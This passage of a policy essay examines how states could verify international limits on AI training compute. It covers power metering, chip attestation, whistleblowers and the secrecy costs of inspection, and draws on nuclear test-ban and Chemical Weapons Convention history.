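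Even 5.9% is more than seven times the 0.8% that a country with a million chips could leave unexplained. A power meter is therefore far better for warning that training may be under way than for proving how much computing took place. To prove the amount, inspectors would still need logs and re-runs.

### Hardware that can vouch for itself

Hardware attestation means that a chip, or a device attached to it, produces a record of what ran and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. This supports a far more specific claim than a power meter could, namely that a particular program ran on a particular chip with particular data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that functions built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer.

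Some leading chips already have a version of this, confidential computing, which developers designed to keep customers' data private. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the records. New functions added to future chips would take several years to make much difference, because older chips would remain in use.

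Separate devices could record the data that passes between existing chips. Each device would store a cryptographic commitment, a short string that does not reveal the data but can be used later to check that it has not been altered. The operator could later submit the full data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and checked. Software there would check whether the data matched the commitment and complied with the rules, and would report only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method for recording a cluster's traffic this way. It explicitly leaves out undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre, which even perfect records from declared chips would not reveal.

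Estimates of when such devices could be ready differ. Harack and colleagues suggest that design and deployment might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart think one version, which could be added to existing chips, could be designed and tested in under two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that a capable state could defeat both built-in and attached hardware until there is substantial further research. These views are easier to reconcile if building a device is separate from proving that it resists attack, which could take much longer because skilled attackers have to try to defeat the device and fail.

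### What people might reveal

Whistleblowers and interviews can provide evidence for all four tasks, including the search for hidden sites. An employee may report that a secret project exists, or an interviewer may notice that two accounts conflict. If nobody reports anything, inspectors can conclude only that nobody who knew about a violation chose to reveal it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes personnel-based methods, such as whistleblowing and interviews, as relatively simple and well precedented, but says their effectiveness is unclear. Whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and whether interviews work depends on how well those people can lie. Harack and colleagues would not rely on these methods alone to verify an agreement, but they value them because governments could introduce them quickly.

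Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know and decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it that year. With 20 people, the chance is under 10%. Like satellites, whistleblowers are less likely to expose small projects. Their decisions are also not independent in practice, because a government that frightens one employee into silence has probably frightened the others.

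### Gains without a large training run

A limit on large training runs does not cover inference, fine-tuning or work on new algorithms. Developers can improve AI through these activities, so a monitoring system may record full compliance while capabilities rise.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Research needs relatively few chips and data centres, which are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. The proposed remedies therefore rely mostly on people and organisations: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews, financial records, and intelligence about who is likely to take part in forbidden work.

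Testing finished models might reveal a new capability, whatever its source. But inspectors can test only the models they are given, and they have to confirm that those are the models in use. MIRI adds that in 2026 AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

A discovery that stays in a laboratory does limited harm, and deploying a powerful system at scale still takes chips. More efficient training may be a more serious problem, because inspectors must then be able to find smaller clusters.

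### Which agreements can governments verify?

Harack and colleagues rated six examples of AI agreements, from sharing knowledge to regulating weapons.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
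| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" mean that a state which shares knowledge or chips must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse.

The ratings rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: training across many sites loses little efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement might have to cover that work in detail. Harack and colleagues argue that a scheme that survives these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The "yes" for data centres still depends on political will, major investment and unproven hardware. It also applies far less well to data centres that inspectors don't know about.

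Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that governments need very soon. They think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement if there is substantial political will and the monitored countries cooperate to some extent. They say the vast majority of the methods they examine need years of research, but they would let physical access make up for the missing technology. Harack and colleagues would answer "no" today partly because they assume that governments will want to keep the most sensitive computing secret.

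*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible way to address each practical obstacle it identifies, and concludes that states could eventually be confident in the results of verification. For now, only the verification layers that rely on people are close to ready.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, who worked on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Several of the 2026 tests come from people who wrote the earlier proposals or work at the same institutions. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the studies could easily share blind spots.

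### Combining imperfect methods

Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a violation in time, electricity records a 40% chance and whistleblowers a 30% chance. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one reveals it in time is 79%.

However, satellites and electricity records both depend on the size of the site, so they may well miss the same sites. If the electricity records miss everything that the satellites miss, they add nothing, and the chance of detection is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. In that case, an additional whistleblower programme might help more than a better electricity monitor.

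Even with a 79% detection rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose that one of 1,000 sites is breaking the agreement and that the combined system wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. On average, it will correctly flag 0.79 sites and wrongly flag about 10, so only about 7% of the alarms will be real.

How inspectors combine and follow up alarms makes a large difference. The table's first row is the case just described. In the next two rows, each of the three methods has a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The last row adds a visit to every site flagged in the first case. These visits confirm 80% of real violations and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms.

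| Rule for flagging a site | Violations detected | Innocent sites flagged, out of 999 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system with a 1% false-alarm rate | 79% | 10 | 7% |
| Any one of the three methods raises an alarm | 79% | 30 | 3% |
| At least two of the three methods agree | 35% | 0.3 | 54% |
| Combined system, then a visit | 63% | 0.5 | 56% |

Requiring two methods to agree eliminates almost all false alarms but misses nearly two-thirds of violations. If inspectors instead follow up initial alarms with a site visit, the confirmed alarms are just as trustworthy and far more violations are detected. Because nine out of ten initial alarms will be mistaken, an agreement needs a routine way to visit a site without accusing anyone.

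A thousand sites is roughly the number of data centres in the world above 10 megawatts. If inspectors had to watch 10,000 smaller ones and there was still only one violator, the combined system would produce about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Ranking the flaws

The table ranks the main flaws by how serious they are likely to remain after several years of work. The order is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how likely a state is to exploit each flaw.

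| Flaw | What it could hide | Does another method cover it? | Would time and money fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites and untracked chips | 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in one to ten months | Partly, through sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Mostly for new chips, slowly for those already sold |
| Gains without a large training run | An unknown gain in capability, for as long as it stays secret | Only weakly, through people and tests of disclosed models | Probably not |
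| Training spread over several sites | The combined capacity of those sites | Yes, if the chip inventory is complete | Largely, through better inventories and limits on connections |
| Training mistaken for ordinary use | Part of the capacity of declared sites | Yes, through logs, re-runs and network records | Probably |
| Immature hardware | False records from declared chips until better hardware is ready | Yes, through inspectors with extensive access | Probably, within about five years |

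Undeclared sites are the most serious flaw because the other monitoring methods mostly require inspectors to know where the chips are. Secret research is even harder to detect, but it ranks second because its benefits are less certain and a state usually needs many chips to exploit them fully.

Immature hardware would move from the bottom of the table to near the top for an agreement signed in 2026. It could affect every declared chip, and the only substitute would be a level of access that many governments would refuse. A government that can wait five years should treat this flaw as a reason to fund research, but one that fears disaster within two years has to judge how well the agreement would work with existing hardware.

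Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones. All five of the 2026 experiments likewise test or simulate the monitoring of known machines. Better results from such tests would make declared data centres easier to verify, but would do almost nothing about the flaw at the top of the table. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should switch to searching for hidden sites, because progress there may be harder.

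## What inspection costs the inspected state

Governments could close many of the gaps in monitoring by letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. The United States proposed this in the early 1980s, in the first round of talks on the INF Treaty. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American plants and might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Both sides settled for visits to listed sites and accepted the remaining gaps.

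An inspected state loses more in secrecy than in money. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency-security trade-off. They treat the budget for inspections as negligible beside the cost of an arms race or a war. Baker estimates very roughly that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections.

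### A floor and a ceiling

The model has two states. One might build a new weapon, and the other might respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. In each round, the second state either takes one of these costly actions or offers a settlement of their dispute. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in the weapon. Monitoring may reveal the investment, and is more likely to do so if the state is open. If the weapon succeeds, both states learn of it and the second state has to offer better terms.

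Without a deal, the first state stays closed and invests, and the other tolerates this or fights. A deal saves both of them those costs, and part of the saving can reward the first state for holding back. It will comply if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

where τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an investment, λ is the chance that the investment succeeds in a single round, S is the total saving from the deal, W is what the state could obtain once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of investing, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one.

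The condition sets a minimum for τ, the share of attempts that monitoring reveals. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1, W − V is 3 and k is 0.1. Monitoring then has to reveal at least 52% of attempts if an attempt has a 25% chance of success per round, and at least 70% if the chance is 30%. A state that can build a weapon quickly therefore has to be monitored much more closely.

If satellites and spies alone can gather the minimum information needed to verify compliance (the floor), the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If they can't, the inspected state has to open up, but only to a certain level of access (the ceiling). Above that level, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons designed around what it has learned, than to keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. In that case, a deal is possible only if the ceiling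 is at least as high as the floor.

A simplified example shows how the gap between them can close. Suppose that monitoring must catch 40% of violations to deter cheating, as in the earlier case, and that satellites alone catch 20%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state, and that each further ten percentage points of detection requires access that reveals secrets. The inspecting state keeps the deal until those secrets are worth more than 50 to it.

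| Value of secrets revealed per ten points of detection | Highest safe level of detection | Levels that suit both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 40% to 70% |
| 20 | 45% | 40% to 45% |
| 30 | 37% | None |

If cheating carried so light a penalty that the floor was 80%, a value of 10 would already be too much.

The top row corresponds to Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If access revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because that state could open up until the other side was satisfied. This result depends on access making detection nearly immediate, so that a cheater gains no head start. An AI developer would gain a head start if it could copy a forbidden model before inspectors reacted.

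### What else inspectors might see

An inspecting state can badly misread a refusal, as the United States did with Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing United Nations inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office for protection. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

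Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to know, since Washington was already trying to remove Saddam and might have continued anyway. But the case gives strong reason not to treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

Between the world wars, Britain worried that inspections would reveal its military weakness. The Admiralty warned the cabinet in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers worried about how such a discovery would affect France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack. But France would not accept limits on armies and aircraft without inspections. The great powers ended up limiting large warships, which took years to build and which spies and journalists could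 count in the shipyards.

During the second round of INF talks, the United States proposed a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a claim that access would endanger security is sincere, as Saddam's fears were, or mainly protects an institution from embarrassment.

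Coe and Vaynman chose cases that vary in period, weapons and countries, and the officials they quote did worry about exposure. It is harder to show that this worry was decisive, because a government that wants to win an arms race can always blame inspections for its refusal to end one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks the prior question of why adversaries would negotiate at all.

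### Where AI computing falls

Daley uses a 2023 study by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, to explain why some technologies have a harsher trade-off than others. Vaynman and Volpe rate a technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how much else an inspector would see.

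| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: satellites can do much of the work | Warships: outside observation or restricted visits are usually enough |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: inspectors need close access, but states can tolerate it | Biotechnology: inspectors need access that states will probably refuse |

Uranium enrichment looks much the same whether the product is for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside the plant. They learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or wider industry. A fermenter can also serve either purpose, producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, but inspectors who enter the building to check it may see valuable commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons.

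A technology can also become harder to control by agreement as its uses change. In 1967, when the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, satellites did only a few jobs and American intelligence expected to recognise an orbiting bomb. By the 1980s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would risk disclosing too much.

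AI computing is only partly distinguishable. A large data centre is easy to see, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one. The detectors described earlier might distinguish training from other work, but they could not show whether the resulting model was for a hospital or an army. Computing is also highly integrated already, and probably becoming more so. One cluster may serve customers, researchers, an intelligence agency and a military programme. Daley points out that someone checking a run on such a cluster could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

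Daley therefore places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI and expect this tension to defeat controls on its military uses. However, they are considering inspections of a system's code. Their evidence covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors. A rule on the number and use of chips requires much less than a rule on what a military system's software does, so it has a better chance of succeeding.

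Governments could also keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and colleagues recommend. A state could do its military computing in separate buildings and open the rest to inspectors. But if inspectors never enter the military buildings, the agreement has a gap where the other side is most suspicious.

### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, negotiators reduced the trade-off to a number and argued over it. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three stopped seven months later, after a rush of last-minute tests. The moratorium held for nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), while diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban.

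Underground tests were the main difficulty. Seismologists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and a cheating state might also muffle a test by setting it off in a very large cavity. Daley notes that this method, called decoupling, was real, but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs a tester might leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

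Washington and London wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow argued that instruments outside a country's borders were adequate. According to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, the Western powers also feared that signing without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements. A document published by ICAAD describes a dispute among American officials, apparently in the spring of 1959, over whether detection had to police the ban or only deter violations.

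Each side's number moved a good deal over the next few years.

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10, in informal talks | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 0, with underground tests left out | 0 |

The figures for 1960, 1961 and February 1963 come from a chronology in TIME. When Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". It had resumed testing that September, and the moratorium was over.

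The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of Kennedy-era documents, shows that the two sides also disagreed over who would run the system. The West wanted a single administrator, while Khrushchev wanted a three-man body and objected that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party".

Both governments looked for ways to reassure each other while revealing little. The United States wanted to set off nuclear devices for seismic research, but the Soviets would not accept that these were not weapons tests. In March 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *4. Memorandum of Conversation, March 2*, Kennedy's disarmament adviser John McCloy proposed opening devices of obsolete design to inspection. The defence secretary and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, though the latter said this would require new legislation. In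 1962 Soviet leaders became interested in "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that would record tremors without inspectors. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the boxes to replace inspection visits.

Soviet officials came away from two private conversations with the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, believing that he had offered two to four inspections. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this, but no interpreter had been present. On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that the United States had not made it. In April 1963 the Western powers formally proposed seven inspections a year and seven automatic stations, according to an official history at the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviets would not accept more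 than three stations.

No calculation could have shown that seven inspections a year were enough and three were not. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year, inspectors visit some of them at random, and a visit always identifies a nuclear test. The chance of catching at least one test then depends heavily on how many of the 20 are tests.

| Secret tests among 20 tremors | Caught with three inspections | Caught with seven |
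|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

If a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter, neither quota would deter a single test, only the larger would deter two, and both would deter five. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which would raise all these figures, but a visit might also find nothing at the site of a real test. The right number of inspections therefore depended on how many tests the Soviets would need to gain anything and how much they feared being caught, neither of which seismologists could determine.

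Daley seems right to conclude that each proposed number of inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's own advisers disagreed about the number, and the British wanted fewer inspections than the Americans did while looking at the same evidence. Khrushchev withdrew and restored his offer although Soviet geology had not changed. Science did have some influence, since new American seismic results in the summer of 1962 gave Washington a reason to ask for less.

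### What the 1963 treaty gave up

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing", according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The envoys replied that they would still prefer a ban on all nuclear tests, but would accept a ban without inspections that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three countries signed the limited ban on August 5, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

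Verifying the treaty did not require governments to tell underground tests from earthquakes, because the treaty no longer covered underground tests. The governments had left an activity uncovered to avoid the risk of missing violations. This was an excellent trade for anyone worried about radioactive fallout but a poor one for anyone who wanted to stop the development of new weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month of the signing.

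Scientists later made possible much of the verification that had been missing. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has still not entered into force, but its network of about 300 sensor stations is already operating.

Negotiators on AI could make a similar exchange by limiting only training runs in data centres large enough to see from space. Such an agreement would be easy to monitor, but like the 1963 treaty, it would encourage states to move their work to where it was still allowed. The harm would depend on how inconvenient smaller or scattered runs were to organise and how well they worked compared with the restricted ones.

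### How the problems feed each other

Daley argued in August 2026 that for AI these difficulties reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts the access it gives, so the other side is less certain that the state is complying. Politicians, soldiers and officials there whose consent the agreement needs cite this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

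AI can speed up the extraction of sensitive information from inspection data. Software that recognises a forbidden training run in electricity records can also extract other facts from them. Even a series of reports confirming only that a site complied may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific publications and chip shipments, the reports may reveal when the next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could infer from the same data in five years, with better software.

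In the floor-and-ceiling example, suppose that every ten points of detection gained through access reveal secrets worth 20. The ceiling is 45%, just above the floor, so a deal is possible. Better software then raises what satellites can detect alone from 20% to 30%, but it also triples what the inspecting state can learn from the same access, from 20 to 60. The ceiling falls to 38%, below the floor, and a deal is no longer possible. If the software had only doubled what access reveals, the ceiling would have been 42.5%, and a deal would still have been possible. Better monitoring can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether its ability to detect violations improves faster than its ability to uncover secrets.

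Daley gives historical parallels for this loop but does not estimate its strength. The loop need not continue indefinitely. In the test-ban talks, the American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven while the argument about spying continued. That is the opposite of what the loop predicts, although the two sides never agreed on a number. In the INF talks, the United States reduced its demands and the Soviet Union accepted more access than before. The loop seems most dangerous where technical change keeps reopening the question of what verification is adequate, which happens more with AI than it did with missiles.

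### Revealing less

The obvious way to limit what inspectors learn is to design checks that reveal compliance and little else. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust inspectors to ignore what they see.

Some cryptographic tools can limit what an inspection reveals. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets an operator prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. A government would also want to know what a whole system leaks over years of use against a hostile intelligence service, and nobody has shown that yet. Even a perfect proof limits only what its own messages reveal, so a rival could still combine the result with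 intelligence from elsewhere.

The number of messages also affects how much a state reveals. A single yes-or-no answer each year reveals almost nothing. Hourly answers from 100 sites come to 876,000 a year, enough to show when each site is busy if the questions touch on its workload. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, designers will have to choose between secrecy and early warning, because infrequent reports protect secrets better but a forbidden run might finish before the next one.

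Another option is a neutral facility, such as the jointly checked data centre described earlier. It resembles the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest as a way to avoid the trade-off. Both states must then believe that the facility's reports will be honest and that the other state has not infiltrated it. Khrushchev did not believe that a third party would report honestly, and Iraq had good reason to suspect infiltration. Replacing people with machines removes some ways to infiltrate the monitor but adds others, because each state has to trust hardware the other may have helped build. No pair of rival states has yet built such a facility.

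Managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors may see and measure, has a much longer record. The INF sensor worked this way. Baker adds that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing a list of data centres should not be unthinkable after that. Missiles were easier to verify than training runs, though, because the sensor could identify a missile by its size and shape, and a training run has no size or shape to measure.

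The choice of rule therefore affects how much a state must reveal to inspectors. Checking whether chips are switched off takes only a power reading. Checking whether a run exceeded a limit requires records of the computation, though perhaps only in encrypted form. Checking whether a model is meant for military use might require access to the developer's plans. Similarly, the Iran nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no routine monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission because visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and Iran might have refused a deal that required such visits.

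States may also accept more access after they have experience with limited access. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for instance, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Daley would start with joint tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. Laboratories, chip makers and security agencies would measure both what a system detects and what it leaks. AI negotiators could not wait two decades for the results, as the test-ban negotiators did. Daley expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not break it, because some leakage will remain and each government will still have to decide how much it can tolerate.

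## How domestic politics sets the standard of proof

Experts can estimate how often a monitoring system would miss a violation, but they cannot calculate what miss rate is acceptable. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) treats that decision as a political problem in its own right. The problem arises partly because no authority above states can certify that a rival is complying with an agreement, so each government has to judge from incomplete evidence. It also arises because people use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want.

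In Gallagher's account, governments agreed on verification when the main political actors at home and abroad wanted a deal and believed they could accept the drawbacks of workable monitoring. Talks failed partly because the superpowers treated monitoring as a contest, which increased the pressure to cheat and to spy. They also failed because actors who did not want significant arms control deliberately made verification harder to design. Her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, describes how slowly coalitions form when governments are divided internally as well as from each other. Daley draws from it the rule that the limits of the instruments narrow the range of plausible claims, and political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

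The voting rule affects how much imperfection in verification a legislature tolerates. Suppose all 100 US senators accept that monitoring would catch 60% of significant violations in time, and that the harm from a missed violation would be 300 on the scale used earlier. They disagree only about how likely the other side is to cheat.

| Chance of cheating they expect | Detection they need | Number of senators |
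|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 55 |
| 50% | 67% | 15 |
| 80% | 82% | 30 |

The agreement has 55 votes, a majority but 12 short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. To pass, it would need monitoring that catches 67% of violations, compared with 39% if a simple majority were enough.

The standard can also change while the monitoring stays the same. In 1976 the US arms control agency judged the Biological Weapons Convention to be in the American interest despite its weak verification. SIPRI's chapter on the politics of verification contrasts this with a 1980s speech in which Vice-President George Bush blamed persistent allegations of cheating on the treaty's lack of "any form of effective verification and enforcement". Those allegations gave Washington more reason to worry, but the treaty's monitoring had been just as weak in 1976.

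Intelligence estimates can also shift with the political mood. The CIA was fairly optimistic about verification during the SALT talks of the early 1970s. In 1976, as support for détente weakened, a panel of critics known as Team B reviewed the agency's work. The CIA's estimates of Soviet capabilities changed considerably afterward.

### When verification stands in for another objection

In his 1985 SIPRI chapter, Allan Krass doubted that governments always meant what they said about verification. The Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, but Krass quotes an analysis that found many of its officials opposed "the very concept" of such a ban. During SALT, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon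 must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept. Moscow used the same tactic, attaching offers of inspection to plans for total disarmament that nobody expected to succeed.

Krass also warned against dismissing every doubt as a tactic. He thought the great majority of arms control proposals raised some genuine concerns about verification, and that the line between real and spurious concerns was "shifting and indistinct".

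Edward Teller and other leaders of the American weapons laboratories opposed a nuclear test ban and encouraged their staff to work out how a country might evade one. In 1959 and 1960, this effort produced the idea of muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity. The laboratories had an obvious interest in continued testing, but the flaw they found in verification was real.

The political argument over a nuclear test ban was about what followed from the uncertainty in monitoring. *The politics of verification: Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons*, a 1993 article in the journal *Science & Global Security*, accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw. Krass is more forgiving, because seismic estimates have wide margins of error and even an honest scientist has to choose between a cautious and a hopeful reading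 of them. The scientist's employer may well influence that choice. Krass also noticed that one Livermore scientist's article against a ban never mentioned verification and instead gave military and technological objections, which more seismic stations would not have answered.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and lets inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. The US Senate approved it on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997).

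Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention admitted that it would miss small violations. Defense Secretary William Cohen had testified that detecting illicit production of small quantities would be "extremely difficult", although large-scale production and stockpiling would be easier to find. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record (1997), one supporter conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, but pointed out that without the treaty such a programme "won't violate anything". American intelligence agencies would have to watch for chemical weapons with or without the treaty, and the treaty would give them declarations and inspections to use.

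Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention included three former defence secretaries, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and James Schlesinger, whose statements appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota cited reports that Russia was developing new chemical weapons designed to evade the treaty and that China, which had signed it, was selling weapons components to Iran. He said he would vote for the treaty only with strong conditions, including "a high degree of confidence" that the United States could detect significant violations.

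One proposed condition, Condition 33, put a number on this demand. It would have kept the United States out until the president could certify high confidence in detecting, within a year, the illicit production or storage of a single metric ton of chemical agent. Supporters of the treaty said no president would ever be able to certify that. They also thought one ton was too low a threshold. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war, and Defense Department studies found that seriously disrupting American military logistics would take several hundred to a thousand tons.

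A ton was a more reasonable threshold for anyone worried about terrorism. General John Shalikashvili, the country's top military officer, agreed that a ton could have a real political impact if terrorists used it against unprotected people. But rejecting the treaty would not have made it easier to find a hidden ton.

The Senate removed condition 33 and four others that supporters called "killer" conditions. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify, and another would have made it wait for countries such as China, North Korea and Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists the 28 conditions that remained. Several reduced the harm a missed violation could do. For example, the Pentagon had to equip and train its forces to fight in contaminated areas, and the president had to report on each country's compliance every year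 and act against violations that threatened national security. In the formula, equipping and training forces lowers V, the loss from a missed violation, and acting against violators can lower R, the loss from a violation that monitoring finds in time.

The treaty also had advantages that had little to do with verification. A law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1985 already committed the United States to destroying its chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. It would take effect on April 29 whether or not the Senate approved it. If the Senate refused, Americans could not serve as inspectors, and the chemical industry stood to lose as much as $600 million in sales. The Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated the treaty, which made it easier for Republicans to support. President Clinton wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, promising to withdraw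 from the treaty if it backfired, and The Independent reported that this letter won Lott's vote.

In September 1996, when Bob Dole was running for president against Clinton, a senator complained in the Congressional Record (1996) that Dole and other opponents of the treaty were demanding a level of detection they knew to be impossible. By the following April, Dole supported the treaty. Monitoring had not improved much in those seven months, but the election was over and the administration had accepted the 28 conditions. Dole may have believed that the conditions met his concerns, or he may no longer have needed the issue for his campaign.

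### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1999

Two and a half years later, on October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear test explosions by 48 votes to 51, with 67 needed for approval (USIS Washington File, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present". The treaty would have set up international monitoring and allowed short-notice inspections (Kimball, *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, 1999).

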